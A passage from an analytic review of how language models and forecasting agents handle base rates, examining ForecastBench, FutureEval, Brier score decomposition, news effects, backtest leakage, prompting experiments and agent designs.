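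Differences in accuracy between common and rare diseases are also hard to interpret. *MoBayes* (2026) describes a system that combines a language model with a separate Bayesian calculation. The system was about equally good at diagnosing common and rare diseases, whereas GPT-5.4 alone did much worse on rare ones. The paper attributes GPT-5.4's gap to its training text, in which common diseases appear more often. That may be right, but a doctor with perfect knowledge of prevalence would also miss more of the rare diseases, because the common disease is usually the better guess when symptoms are ambiguous. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show whether the model favors common diseases as strongly as their actual frequency justifies.

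*One Score, Two Decisions* also has trouble separating how common a disease is from how much has been written about it. It matched diseases on frequency in text, and all seven models in the comparison still did better on the less rare ones, but it doesn't claim to have isolated an effect of prevalence.

Brodeur and colleagues tested o1 on 79 patients admitted through a Boston emergency department. Because the patients were chosen at random rather than by editors, diseases appeared about as often as they do among admitted patients there. With only the information available at triage, o1 found the exact or a very close diagnosis for 66% of them, compared with 54% and 48% for two experienced physicians. This is better evidence than any quiz that a model's sense of what is common is good enough to be useful. But the graders scored lists of up to five diagnoses, without probabilities, so a model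 could do well while greatly overstating the chance of each one.

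## Forecasts of real events

The correct probability that a central bank will cut interest rates next month is unknown, but the outcome will be known soon. Researchers can therefore ask a model for the probabilities of such events, wait for the outcomes and measure how accurate it was. People want accuracy from a forecaster, but it is only an indirect guide to base-rate neglect.

### Models and skilled forecasters in late 2026

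The two main tests are ForecastBench and FutureEval. Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program generates from regularly updated figures such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are market questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. For a human comparison, 39 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) answered one set of questions in July 2024.

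The organisers announced their main result in July 2026, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system came from Cassi AI and uses several models to make forecasts from retrieved articles and another to combine their reasoning. The accuracy of Cassi's system did not differ significantly from the superforecasters' (one-sided p = 0.41), and neither did that of the leading entries from xAI and Google DeepMind (p between 0.14 and 0.16). On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast. The institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future?*, reported a Brier score of 0.101 for GPT-4.5, the best model at the time, and 0.081 for the superforecasters.

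The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove equality. The human forecasts are also two years old, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable with time. *Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, adds that the 2024 participants worked largely alone and that teams that discuss and update their forecasts do better.

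Metaculus' *FutureEval* provides a more recent comparison with human forecasters. Developers enter bots, which typically combine language models with a news search, and ten professional forecasters answer some of the same questions without the bots seeing their answers. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, so a gap at least this large would occur about 94% of the time if the teams were equally good. The bot team's earlier scores against the professionals were −11.3 and −8.9 in late 2024, −17.7 and −20.03 in the first half of 2025, and −1.25 in spring 2026. Humans still took the top four places in the individual rankings.

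In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) concludes that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised systems. The experts Alexander consulted thought AI was still worse than superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

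These results are for whole systems. Metaculus's own bots, for example, are prompted to favour the status quo, and some other entrants use models trained for forecasting. A good ranking therefore doesn't show how the underlying model treats base rates without a prompt to consider them.

### What a Brier score contains

Suppose 20 of 100 questions resolve yes. Someone who answers 20% every time has a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16, while someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. A forecaster with a good estimate of how often such questions resolve yes can therefore score 0.16 without knowing anything about the individual questions.

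The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the Brier score has three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + outcome uncertainty

The calculation starts by grouping questions that received the same forecast. Calibration error is the squared difference between a group's forecast and the share of its questions that resolved yes, averaged over all the questions. Resolution is the squared difference between that share and the overall yes rate, averaged in the same way. It is high when the forecaster has separated likely events from unlikely ones, and it improves the score by lowering it. Outcome uncertainty is the overall yes rate multiplied by the overall no rate (here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16), so it depends only on the questions.

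Now suppose each question comes with some evidence. For 20 of the questions, the evidence is 6 times as probable if the event will happen as if it won't. For the other 80, the evidence is 2.25 times as probable if the event won't happen as if it will. With a base rate of 20%, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 60% for events in the first group and 10% for those in the second. A forecaster who read the evidence correctly but ignored the base rate would start from even odds and answer 86% and 31%.

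| Forecaster | Calibration error | Resolution | Outcome uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Always 50% | 0.09 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Base rate and evidence (60% or 10%) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Evidence only (86% or 31%) | 0.048 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.168 |

The forecaster who ignores the base rate ranks the questions by likelihood as well as the Bayesian forecaster does, but scores slightly worse than someone who ignores the evidence and always answers 20%. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) uses the Brier skill score, which measures proportional improvement over always answering the overall yes rate. The Bayesian forecaster's skill score is 25%, and that of the forecaster who ignores the base rate is −5%.

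When every question has the same base rate, as here, neglect damages only calibration, because it shifts the log-odds of every answer by the same amount. When base rates differ between questions, neglect can also damage resolution. For example, a model that neglects base rates would assign the same probability to a record-warm July and a pope's resignation if the headlines about them were equally suggestive, although record-warm Julys have been far more common. Poor calibration doesn't prove neglect, because a tendency to answer yes or to stay near 50% would also cause it.

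The constant forecast can be hard to beat on real questions. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) tested two small open models on 500 ForecastBench market questions, of which 15% resolved yes. The ranking column gives the chance that a question that resolved yes had a higher forecast than one that resolved no.

| Forecaster | Average forecast | Correct ranking | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
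| Market prices | not reported | not reported | 0.074 |
| Always 15% | 15% | 50% | 0.127 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no news | 33% | 71% | 0.159 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news | 49% | 72% | 0.250 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with news, stricter set-up | 39% | 74% | 0.184 |
| Hermes 3 8B, no news | 42% | 72% | 0.192 |
| Hermes 3 8B with news | 48% | 75% | 0.226 |

The stricter set-up kept fewer articles and used a prompt that stressed base rates. Every version of the models distinguished likely events from unlikely ones to some extent, but all of them scored worse than a constant forecast of 15%. With news, Qwen's forecasts were on average 34 percentage points too high, which accounts for 0.116 (0.34²) of its score of 0.250.

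Neglect would produce this pattern, but the other causes of poor calibration would also fit. The comparison is also a little unfair to the models, because nobody could have known the 15% exactly in advance. Both are small models from 2024, so the result is useful as a caution about how to read scores but doesn't describe current systems.

### When the prompt includes a market price

On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. A price of 8 cents for a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens implies a probability of about 8%. That probability is closer to a posterior than to a base rate, because traders have already considered how often such events happen and what is special about this case. A model that copies it can score well without using a base rate.

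*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares 527 ForecastBench entries with the prices their forecasters had seen. It finds that 442 did significantly worse than the price and that none did demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the price.

The same analysis compares ForecastBench's own baseline models with and without the price. It uses the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Always answering 50% gives 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. The median was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, while copying the price exactly would have given 70.9.

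A score of 51.5 is surprisingly low, because a constant forecast of 15% would score about 64 if ForecastBench's market questions resolve yes about as rarely as those in Lu and Zhang's sample. The baseline models lacked the tools of the specialised systems and span several generations, so their score is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. But it suggests that many models had no good sense of how rarely these questions resolve yes, or failed to use it.

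Good Judgment describes two more signs of reliance on prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. When the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on US Federal Reserve decisions, the system listed market trackers as its "outside view" anchors in its rationale for one forecast. But a market price is not a record of similar cases, so this label doesn't show that the system consulted a base rate. Following prices may still be sensible. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the consensus on heavily traded markets, but combining its forecasts with the consensus was more accurate than the consensus alone.

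The benchmark Prophet Arena also gives models the market price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 23 models on 1,367 events from the prediction market Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. All the models received the same news and prices. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market had 0.187, a difference well within the margin of error. In a smaller experiment, models with only the market data did almost as well on average as models that also had news. GPT-5's score is therefore mainly evidence that it could use the market's good forecasts without making them worse.

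Several models did better than the market when the outcome was still far off, and the market did better near the end, as news came in. Early forecasts depend more on how often similar events happen, so this may be a sign of good general knowledge. But the models could see the market price at every stage, so this isn't a clean test.

Yang and colleagues also call the models conservative, because they gave lower probabilities than the market did to outcomes that then occurred. But this comparison covers only markets that resolved yes, where a higher forecast always looks better. Suppose 100 markets have a price of 95% and 80 of them resolve yes. A model that said 80% for all 100 would be perfectly calibrated, yet it would look too conservative on the 80 that resolved yes. Even if the models' forecasts really were too low, that wouldn't be enough to show base-rate neglect, because the market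 price combines the base rate with the evidence and the models could be giving too little weight to either.

### Which questions test the use of base rates

Questions about regular time series can be checked against past data, so the reference class is rarely in dispute. They test whether a system can look up a frequency and use it. Some of them can't reveal base-rate neglect because the base rate is so close to 50% that neglecting it hardly changes the answer. For example, a share price is higher after a month a little more than half the time. Asking whether the price will rise by more than 20% in a month is a much better test.

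Base-rate neglect does the most harm when events are rare, but the Brier score is not very sensitive to it there. If an event has a 1% chance of happening, a forecaster who answers 5% has exaggerated the risk fivefold, yet their expected score is only 0.0016 worse than if they had answered 1%. A hundred such questions would produce about one event, so it would take a great many questions to distinguish between forecasters who give these two answers.

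One-off political events, such as the first summit between two leaders, have no obvious reference class, so it is especially hard to tell whether a poor forecast resulted from base-rate neglect.

A base rate can also go out of date. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. These are seven famous questions in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved one in the 26 years since the prizes began, a rate of about 4% a year. Alexander lists the 5% among the forecasts that underestimated AI. It isn't clear how the forecasters arrived at it, but staying close to the historical rate would have given a similar figure. They may have needed a different reference class, such as hard mathematical problems attempted with the latest models.

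Results by question type are sparse, but they suggest that base rates are a relative strength of the best systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's preliminary leaderboard had 17 submissions above the superforecasters on dataset questions, while the institute named only Cassi's as above them on market questions. The institute suggests that models have an advantage on dataset questions because these reward looking up data and establishing base rates. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) likewise argues that AI can ground almost every part of a forecast in explicit historical base rates, because it can do in half an hour research that would take a person a week. De Neufville works with Preseen, which builds AI forecasters.

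The spring 2026 season of FutureEval showed a similar pattern. Metaculus reports that the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points on 21 numeric questions, but lost by 2.51 on 63 yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on nine multiple-choice questions. These samples are too small for much confidence, and numeric questions also test how well a forecaster describes a whole range of outcomes.

Good Judgment objects that ForecastBench's two types of question are not clearly distinct, since the market questions include one on whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Splitting the results by how common each outcome is would be more useful for studying base rates, because a forecaster who neglected them would overstate the chance of rare outcomes and understate the chance of common ones.

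Dominus comes close to this by grouping questions by market price. Compared with the market, the average entry did worst when the price was near 0 or 100% and best when it was near 50%. The difference was 0.035 on the Brier scale, but only 0.013 among the 90 strongest entries. Giving too little weight to base rates would produce this pattern, but so would a general reluctance to give extreme answers. Matching the market is also easier when the price is near 50%.

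Systems that look up frequencies have a clear advantage over models that rely on memory. Yang and colleagues tested models on 100 Kalshi events from before the models' training ended. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout reported recognising weather and political events, but were wrong about almost all of them. A model with such unreliable recall couldn't estimate a base rate from remembered cases.

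### When news makes forecasts worse

News gives a forecaster evidence about the particular case, which should improve the forecast. But it could make the forecast worse if vivid details lead the forecaster to neglect the base rate.

*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026; first released in November 2025) tested this on 150 questions from prediction markets, 25 in each of six categories. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered each question without news and then again with up to ten news snippets. The table shows how often the models were right on average, and how often GPT-5, the newest, was right.

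| Category | Four models, no news | Four models, news | GPT-5, no news | GPT-5, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entertainment | 63% | 49% | 52% | 56% |
| Finance | 47% | 59% | 56% | 60% |
| Geopolitics | 85% | 80% | 84% | 84% |
| Politics | 67% | 68% | 64% | 72% |
| Sports | 52% | 59% | 52% | 56% |
| Technology | 68% | 58% | 68% | 68% |

News improved accuracy in finance and sports and reduced it in entertainment and technology. Average accuracy across all categories hardly changed (64% without news and 62% with it). GPT-5 didn't get worse in any category. Each category had 25 questions, so one answer changes a model's accuracy by 4 points, and the smaller differences mean little.

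Karkar and Chopra also report Brier scores, but these are hard to interpret. GPT-4.1 was right on 88% of the geopolitical questions without news and had a Brier score of 0.40. If its figures had been probabilities of a yes, the worst possible score at that accuracy would have been 0.34, with a forecast of 50% on every question it got right and complete certainty on every question it got wrong. The prompt asked for a "confidence", so the figures may instead be the models' confidence in whichever answer they chose.

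The study attributes the harm to several kinds of error and gives an example of each. One question was whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 on 13 June. Without news, a model correctly said no because a breakout in the few remaining trading days was unlikely. After reading about record highs, it said yes. Karkar and Chopra call this recency bias. This example is the most like base-rate neglect, since the natural starting point is how often the index rises that far in a few days. But the model could have started there and then treated the headlines as stronger evidence than they were, which would be an error in v (the weight on the evidence), not in w.

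Another question was whether tariffs on China would be above 150% by the end of June. A model correctly answered no, then switched to yes after reading reports that such a rise was likely. It overestimated the strength of this evidence, because governments announce or hint at many measures that they don't carry out on time.

In the third example, a model had to predict whether applications for MATS, an academic programme, would open in March. The news snippets were mostly about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials, and the model switched to forecasting when registration for the show would open. That is a different reference class, so even using its base rate perfectly wouldn't have helped.

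Lu and Zhang's small models show a more general effect. Their average forecast rose from 20% on questions with no retrieved articles to 46% on questions with three to five. Some of this rise may be reasonable, because newspapers write more about events that could really happen. But news raised the average forecast far above the yes rate and only slightly improved the ranking, as the table of their results shows. Lu and Zhang suggest that the model treated any article on the topic as strong evidence. Nobody appears to have repeated the news experiments on the leading models of late 2026 while varying the base rate.

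### Success, failure and OptimismBench

Forecasts may also be too high because models favor good outcomes. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models about 60 short scenarios, such as whether a person will pass an exam. Each model estimated the probability of success and the probability of failure in separate prompts. The main measure, skew, is the number of percentage points by which the two estimates add up to more than 100.

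The skew was positive for 14 models (4.2 to 16.6 points) and negative for Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7). When a scenario stated the base rate, such as an acceptance rate of 25%, every model repeated it and the skew was zero. This agrees with Jhang's finding that models handle stated base rates well, though here they only had to copy the figure.

Cho and Koshiyama interpret a positive skew as optimism, but their formula treats success and failure alike. A model that gave success 55% and failure 60% would have a skew of +15 and count as optimistic, even though it gave failure the higher probability. Their opening example, a start-up with a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure, has a skew of −15 and would count as pessimistic. A positive skew is better understood as a tendency to overrate whichever outcome the question mentions.

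Skew doesn't measure base-rate neglect either. If only 10% of similar start-ups succeed, a model that assigns 60% to success and 40% to failure may be neglecting the base rate badly, but its skew is zero. The scenarios also have no true answers, and their plausible probabilities lie between 20% and 80%, where neglect does relatively little damage.

Cho and Koshiyama then added one sentence to the scenarios, for example that a founder had ten years of experience in the industry or had never run a start-up. GPT-5.4's average estimates were 20.5 percentage points higher with a favourable sentence than with an unfavourable one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's were 25.8 points higher. A founder's experience could justify a gap of 20.5 points, which near 50% means that the odds of success are only about 2.3 times as high with the favourable sentence. To test for neglect, the researchers would have had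 to vary the base rate as well.

### Leaks in backtests

ForecastBench and FutureEval use questions about events that haven't happened yet. Waiting for the outcomes is slow, so many researchers use backtests instead, in which a model forecasts past events without being given the results. The results can still leak in through the model's training text or a search that returns a later article.

Date limits on searches don't reliably prevent this. Karkar and Chopra set one and still found articles published after the questions were written. Some of these articles effectively gave the answer. They removed the ones they found. Lu and Zhang collected news that a web crawler had saved between June 2024 and September 2025, but the articles' stated dates ran from 1995 to 2029, so they used the date the crawler saved each article instead.

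The choice of questions can also reveal the answer. Suppose a backtest in 2026 uses only questions that have already resolved, and one of them is whether a president will leave office before 2030. The answer must be yes, because the question could not resolve to no until 2030. A set with many such questions has an inflated yes rate, so forecasts that used the correct base rate would look too low.

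Even a modest leak of answers can look like forecasting skill. In the earlier example, where 20 of 100 questions resolved yes, a forecaster who always answers 20% scores 0.16. If a quarter of the answers leaked, with the same share of yeses among them, that forecaster could give the known answers, say 20% for the rest, and score 0.12. The Bayesian forecaster got the same score with real evidence about every question. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* gives leakage as a reason to distrust papers that use backtests to claim parity with superforecasters.

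Leaked results can also hide base-rate neglect. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance to an event that happens in only 2% of similar cases, and the event happens. The model may have ignored the base rate and been lucky, found strong evidence, or read the result. It gets the same excellent score whichever of these it did.

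## Prompts and agent designs that ask for the base rate first

Forecasting courses tell people to start with the outside view. Developers of forecasting systems often add a sentence or two to a language model's prompt with the same advice, as in Forecast-Dojo. This may help, since changing "indicate" to "compute" in one prompt was enough to make GPT-4o use a base rate it had been ignoring. But that prompt stated the base rate. For a real event, the instruction can help only if the model picks a suitable reference class and knows, or can look up, how often the event occurs in that class.

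### Thirty-eight prompts

The largest test of such instructions is *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025), by Schoenegger, Jones, Tetlock and Mellers. In their first study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered 100 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench about events in December 2024, after the models' training data ended. The control prompt asked only for a probability, and each of the other 37 prompts added one idea. No prompt included news, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training.

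Several of the prompts concern base rates. "Base Rate First" asks for the historical frequency of similar events, then tells the model to start there and adjust for the details of the case. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" asks in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. "Multiple Reference Classes" asks for a weighted combination of several classes. "Bayesian Reasoning" tells the model to start with a prior and calculate a new posterior after each piece of information.

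The table compares these with two other prompts. "Chain of Thought" asks the model only to reason step by step, and "Propose-Evaluate-Select" asks it to propose five answers and choose one. A negative change in the Brier score is an improvement.

| Prompt | Brier change, main analysis | Brier change, simple average | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | – | – | 45.3% | 13.4 |
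| Frequency-Based Reasoning | −0.014 | −0.019 | 42.7% | 15.2 |
| Base Rate First | −0.011 | −0.016 | 42.8% | 15.9 |
| Chain of Thought | −0.011 | −0.016 | 43.5% | 17.2 |
| Multiple Reference Classes | −0.004 | −0.009 | 44.3% | 13.9 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | +0.030 | +0.025 | 47.6% | 19.9 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | +0.033 | +0.028 | 47.0% | 17.5 |

The abstract reports "slight benefits" from references to base rates, but the main analysis, a regression that allows for differences between questions and between models, doesn't support this. After correction for the number of prompts, only the last two prompts in the table had significant effects, and both were harmful. The abstract's claim rests on a simpler analysis, which averaged each prompt's difference from the control. In that analysis, Frequency-Based Reasoning and Base Rate First were significantly better than the control even after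 correction (p = 0.022 and 0.036).

The two analyses seem to answer different questions. Schoenegger and colleagues describe both as comparisons with the control, but for nearly every prompt the two figures differ by about 0.005, which is also the average improvement of all 37 prompts over the control. The figures in the main analysis add up to roughly zero as well. This is what would happen if the regression had compared each prompt with the average of the other prompts instead of the control. (The paper also seems to correct these p-values twice. One correction gives 0.25 for Base Rate First, which is still not significant.)

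If that is right, asking for a base rate was a little better than asking for only a number, but not clearly better than the other instructions. Even the advantage over asking for only a number is uncertain, because the simple analysis probably overstates the evidence. It treats about 390 forecasts as independent, although they came from four models answering the same 100 questions.

The Chain of Thought prompt didn't mention base rates, but it improved the score exactly as much as Base Rate First. The benefit may therefore have come from writing something before answering, which the control prompt didn't ask for.

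The base-rate prompts also lowered the average forecast by about 2.5 points. Most questions in a forecasting set usually resolve no, so lower forecasts would improve the score whether or not the model had recalled a relevant frequency. For example, if 35% of the questions resolved yes, lowering the average forecast from 45.3% to 42.8% would by itself improve the Brier score by 0.0045, over a quarter of the gain.

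The second study used the same questions and added two early reasoning models, o1 and o1-mini. It tested 18 longer prompts, some of which combined the more successful prompts from the first study, and found no significant improvement after correction. Combining Base Rate First with Chain of Thought gave a simple average change of −0.007, a smaller improvement than either gave alone with the first four models. A prompt that combined all the successful ideas from research on human judgment did best, at −0.017. The reasoning models responded to the prompts much as the others did.

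These results are weak evidence of how the instruction would affect a model from late 2026. The models in the first study had Brier scores between 0.208 and 0.227, not far below the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%. They also could not look up frequencies. Some of the questions, such as whether a French weather station would be warmer a week later, have base rates too close to 50% to test the instruction.

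### Why the Bayesian prompt did harm

Asking for a base rate did no harm, but asking for Bayesian reasoning did a good deal of harm. This is surprising because both prompts begin with the historical record. Base Rate First then calls for one adjustment, while Bayesian Reasoning calls for a series of updates.

The Bayesian prompt produced the most extreme forecasts of the 38 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.250, compared with 0.185 for the control. This extra spread is enough to explain why its Brier score got worse. Spreading forecasts out improves the score if the higher forecasts go to events that happen more often. If the extra spread is unrelated to the outcomes, the score worsens by the increase in variance, which is 0.250² − 0.185² = 0.028. The score actually worsened by 0.025. Chain of Thought also spread the forecasts out, though less, and its score improved, so its extra spread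 must have been partly related to the outcomes.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the updates went wrong because the models imitated the form of Bayesian updating without the underlying reasoning. Another possibility is that the models counted the same evidence several times. The prompt calls for an update on each new piece of information but contains none, so the model has to come up with its own. For example, a model that starts from 20% and lists three considerations, each of which doubles the odds, ends at 67%. If the three are really one fact in different words, it should end at 33%. A model could make this mistake while giving the base rate its full weight, so a prompt meant to prevent base-rate neglect could make forecasts worse even when the model doesn't neglect the base rate.

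Similar prompts have done poorly elsewhere. In 2025, Wilson used a language model to generate and improve forecasting prompts, and had the impression from skimming the results that prompts with "Bayesian" in their names did worse than Metaculus's standard prompt. Metaculus later reported the same pattern in both rounds of these experiments, but cautioned that the sample was small. The models had news to update on in at least the first round, so a lack of evidence can't fully explain the pattern.

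Wilson compared each optimised prompt with the standard one on 230 new questions, scoring the results against the Metaculus community's forecasts, with higher scores better. The best optimised prompt raised the score of the small GPT-4.1 nano from −6 to 12 and that of GPT-4.1 from 15 to 22, but DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with its optimised prompts than with the standard one. In live forecasting a few months later, GPT-4.1 also did worse with its optimised prompt, scoring 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the standard prompt. Since even an optimised prompt can lose its advantage, an untested sentence about base rates may well do nothing for a new model.

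### Forecasts written as stories

If models forecast better when they start with the record of similar cases, they might forecast worse when they start with a vivid account of one case. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, compared two ways of asking twelve models about events in the second half of 2024. The direct prompt told the model that it was a superforecaster and asked it to consider what might raise or lower the probability, then give a range and a final figure. The narrative prompt asked for a script, set on the day the question resolved, in which the forecasters Nate Silver and Philip Tetlock discuss the event. The models had the same news summaries with both prompts.

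| Model | Brier score, direct | Brier score, story |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.135 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.154 | 0.184 |
| o4-mini | 0.159 | 0.198 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.181 | 0.235 |
| GPT-4o | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.192 | 0.187 |

Most models did worse with the story, and o3 lost its lead. The differences for GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B are well within the margin of error.

Base-rate neglect is a possible cause, because a script needs specific events, and describing them in detail can make them seem more probable than they are. But the story is also set after the outcome is known, and its prompt insists that the two experts are never wrong, which could easily push the model towards confident answers. The story prompt also replaces the forecasting advice in the direct prompt. Lu's comparison shows that the story format as a whole was harmful, but it doesn't show which part was responsible.

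Imagining what might happen doesn't necessarily make forecasts worse. Schoenegger and colleagues tested a prompt that asks the model to imagine that the event has occurred and explain why, then to imagine that it hasn't and explain that too. The prompt scored 0.013 better than the control, but the difference wasn't significant. Explaining both outcomes may keep the model from giving either one too much weight, but nobody has compared explaining one outcome with explaining both on the same questions.

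### A separate report for the outside view

A model that does no research has to rely on its memory for the base rate. Agents, systems that let a model search and use other tools over several steps, can look it up. The bot that won Metaculus's tournament in the second quarter of 2025 did this in two stages.

1. It wrote separate research reports. One covered the outside view and the other the inside view. Each report took six or seven steps of searching Google and reading web pages.
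2. It then made five final predictions. Two came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (later Sonnet 4), two from o4-mini and one from o3.

A model that reads twenty articles about a possible merger and one table of how often announced mergers go through can easily overlook the table. Putting historical rates in a separate report makes them harder to skip, and lets the developer, who goes by Panshul42, see which reference class the bot chose. The bot can still give that report too little weight in its final predictions.

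The bot finished first among 96, with 5,899 points. One of Metaculus's own bots, which fetched news once and ran a short prompt five times with o3, came second with 5,131. The difference was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference wouldn't have shown that the outside-view report was responsible, because the bots also used different models and did different amounts of research. Nobody compared the bot with a version that lacked only the outside-view report.

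The runner-up also used a base rate. Its prompt asked how much time was left, what would happen if nothing changed, and how each outcome could come about. It then said that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is a rough base rate that needs no research, and it suited a tournament in which 80% of the yes-or-no questions resolved no. It could do badly on a question where change is the normal outcome, such as whether a growing company's sales will set another record.

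### Updating in words or by formula

Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a more recent agent and, unusually, tests several of its parts separately. The agent keeps a short written record of its current view, which contains a probability, a level of confidence, the main evidence on each side and the questions still open. It works in a loop:

1. The model reads the question, any market price or base rate supplied with it, and the record of its previous steps.
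2. It rewrites its view and chooses an action, such as searching the web, opening a page or downloading a series of past values.
3. The result goes into the record, and the loop begins again.
4. After at most ten steps, the model submits a probability.

Five independent runs produce five probabilities, which the system combines.

Murphy describes one of five runs in which a model forecast whether the reference site WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. The model started at 50% rather than at a base rate. After its first search, it noted that renaming attempts usually fail, with a base rate below 1%, and dropped to 5%. It then learned that the US president had ordered the change and that Google Maps had made it, and rose to 65%. Moving from 5% to 65% requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 35. The jump could be an overreaction, or the order could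 have shown that ordinary renaming attempts were the wrong reference class. Finally, the model gave more weight to the site's use of fixed map images, which take years to update, and submitted 28%. The answer was no, and the average forecast across the five runs was 57%.

To test whether the written view helped, Murphy ran the same agent without it on up to 400 past ForecastBench questions. Keeping a written view raised the Brier Index, where higher is better, by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but made no clear difference for GPT-5.4 (−0.4).

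Murphy also reports that, on ForecastBench's dataset questions, including the base rate in the prompt (how often questions of that kind had resolved yes) had a negligible effect on the agent, which could find better data by searching. A system with no language model scored 58.3 on these questions just by repeating the base rate, well above the 50 for always answering 50%. The full agent, using Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 62.7. This comparison is probably the best evidence on what supplying a base rate does for a strong agent, and it suggests that the agent would have found the relevant history anyway. It doesn't show how much weight the agent gave to what it found.

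The most relevant comparison here replaced the model's own updates with Bayes' rule, starting from the market price, or from 50% if there was none. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event was going to happen and, in a separate request, if it wasn't. Adding 0.5 to each rating and dividing the first by the second gave a substitute for the likelihood ratio. For example, ratings of 8 and 3 give 8.5/3.5, or about 2.4, which would raise a probability of 20% to 38%.

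Successive searches often return overlapping information, so Murphy also multiplied the logarithm of every ratio by a constant between 0 and 1. This constant corresponds to v, the weight on the evidence. With a constant of 0.35, the same ratings would raise a probability of 20% only to 25%.

| Method, same search results for 80 questions | Brier Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability only | 63.1 | 0.136 |
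| Best version of the explicit formula | 65.7 | 0.117 |
| Model's own updates in words | 70.4 | 0.088 |

The explicit formula did worse even though Murphy chose the constant that gave it the best score on these same questions. The constant was 0.35 for the best version but only 0.05 when the ratings used the raw search results with no record of earlier ones, so in that case the formula did best when it almost ignored the evidence. Asking the model directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio was worse still, because the answers were too large and often had the wrong sign.

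This doesn't mean Bayes' rule is a bad way to forecast, because the formula was only as good as the ratings it used. It gave the starting probability its full weight, but a rating of how typical something looks is a poor substitute for a likelihood. Chen and colleagues also found that exact Bayesian calculation with a model's own numbers could do worse than less coherent updating. Murphy's result makes the double-counting explanation of the harmful Bayesian prompt more plausible, because the formula needed its evidence cut to about a third or less. But the explanation is still a conjecture, since the prompt and the formula used different models and different evidence.

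The whole study is a backtest, and a check found information from after the forecast date in about 1.5% of the search results. This leakage should matter less for comparisons between versions of the agent than for its absolute score, particularly in the last comparison, where every method used the same search results.

### What bot makers report

Most developers don't run experiments like Murphy's, so surveys are the main evidence about what they do. *FutureEval Forecasting Bot-Maker Survey* (grace_mclain, 2026) covers 39 developers who replied after Metaculus's autumn 2025 tournament, including 29 prize winners. Among the winners, those who said they calculated base rates explicitly and rigorously tended to score higher (r = 0.38, p = 0.032). About six of the top 15 (40%) said they did this, compared with about one developer in the lower half (7%). Metaculus recommends the practice and describes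 the evidence as moderate.

The relationship disappeared in the next survey. Metaculus' *What AI forecasting strategy works best* reports a correlation of 0.02 (p = 0.907) between using explicit base rates and score among 41 bots in the spring 2026 tournament. With so few bots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.3. None of the 33 features in the survey had a significant relationship with performance after correction. The two surveys aren't directly comparable, because the earlier figure covers only prize winners and this one covers everyone who replied and forecast at least 100 questions.

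The correlation may be near zero because developers decided for themselves what counted as rigorous, or because a carefully calculated rate for the wrong reference class wouldn't improve a forecast. The strongest models may also look for historical frequencies without being told to, which would leave little difference between bots that request them and bots that don't. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

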